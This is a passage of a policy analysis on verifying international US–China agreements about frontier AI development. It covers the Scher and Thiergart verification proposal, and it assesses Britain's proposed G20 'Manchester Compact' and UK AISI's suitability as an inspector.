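The simplest objection is that inspectors would have nothing to verify, because the United States and China had no agreement limiting frontier AI as of early December 2026. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the proposal that MIRI summarised, concede that such an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights. On that view, money would be better spent on security than on verification.

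Governments may reject an agreement because they cannot verify it, and if they later change their minds, they cannot build the verification equipment in a week. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo argues that better verification would let both countries slow the automated development of AI without trusting each other naively. This works only if both countries want to slow down, and inspectors cannot make them want to. The research is still worth funding, because lacking it when it is needed would be far worse than the expense, and domestic auditors could use much of the same equipment for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

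### The Manchester Compact

Britain is the government now pressing hardest for an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Both the United States and China belong to the G20. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can direct AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in
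- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail covers experts checking companies, not states checking each other. The announcement doesn't explain who would choose the experts, whether a government could reject them, or what a developer could withhold. An American company could satisfy the wording by inviting METR, and a Chinese company by inviting a laboratory in Beijing, but neither government would have much reason to believe the other country's experts.

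*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. UK AISI is a capable testing body, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, and that month the White House had UK AISI shut out of early testing. Beijing could reasonably suspect British inspectors of passing what they learned to Washington. Britain is therefore better placed to host negotiations than to supply the only inspection team.

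Britain also has no domestic law that would show other countries what it is proposing. The government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Rival states could use these standards if they let each government nominate some of the experts and limit how many the other side can reject. If developers choose the experts instead, the standards will suit only countries that already trust each other.
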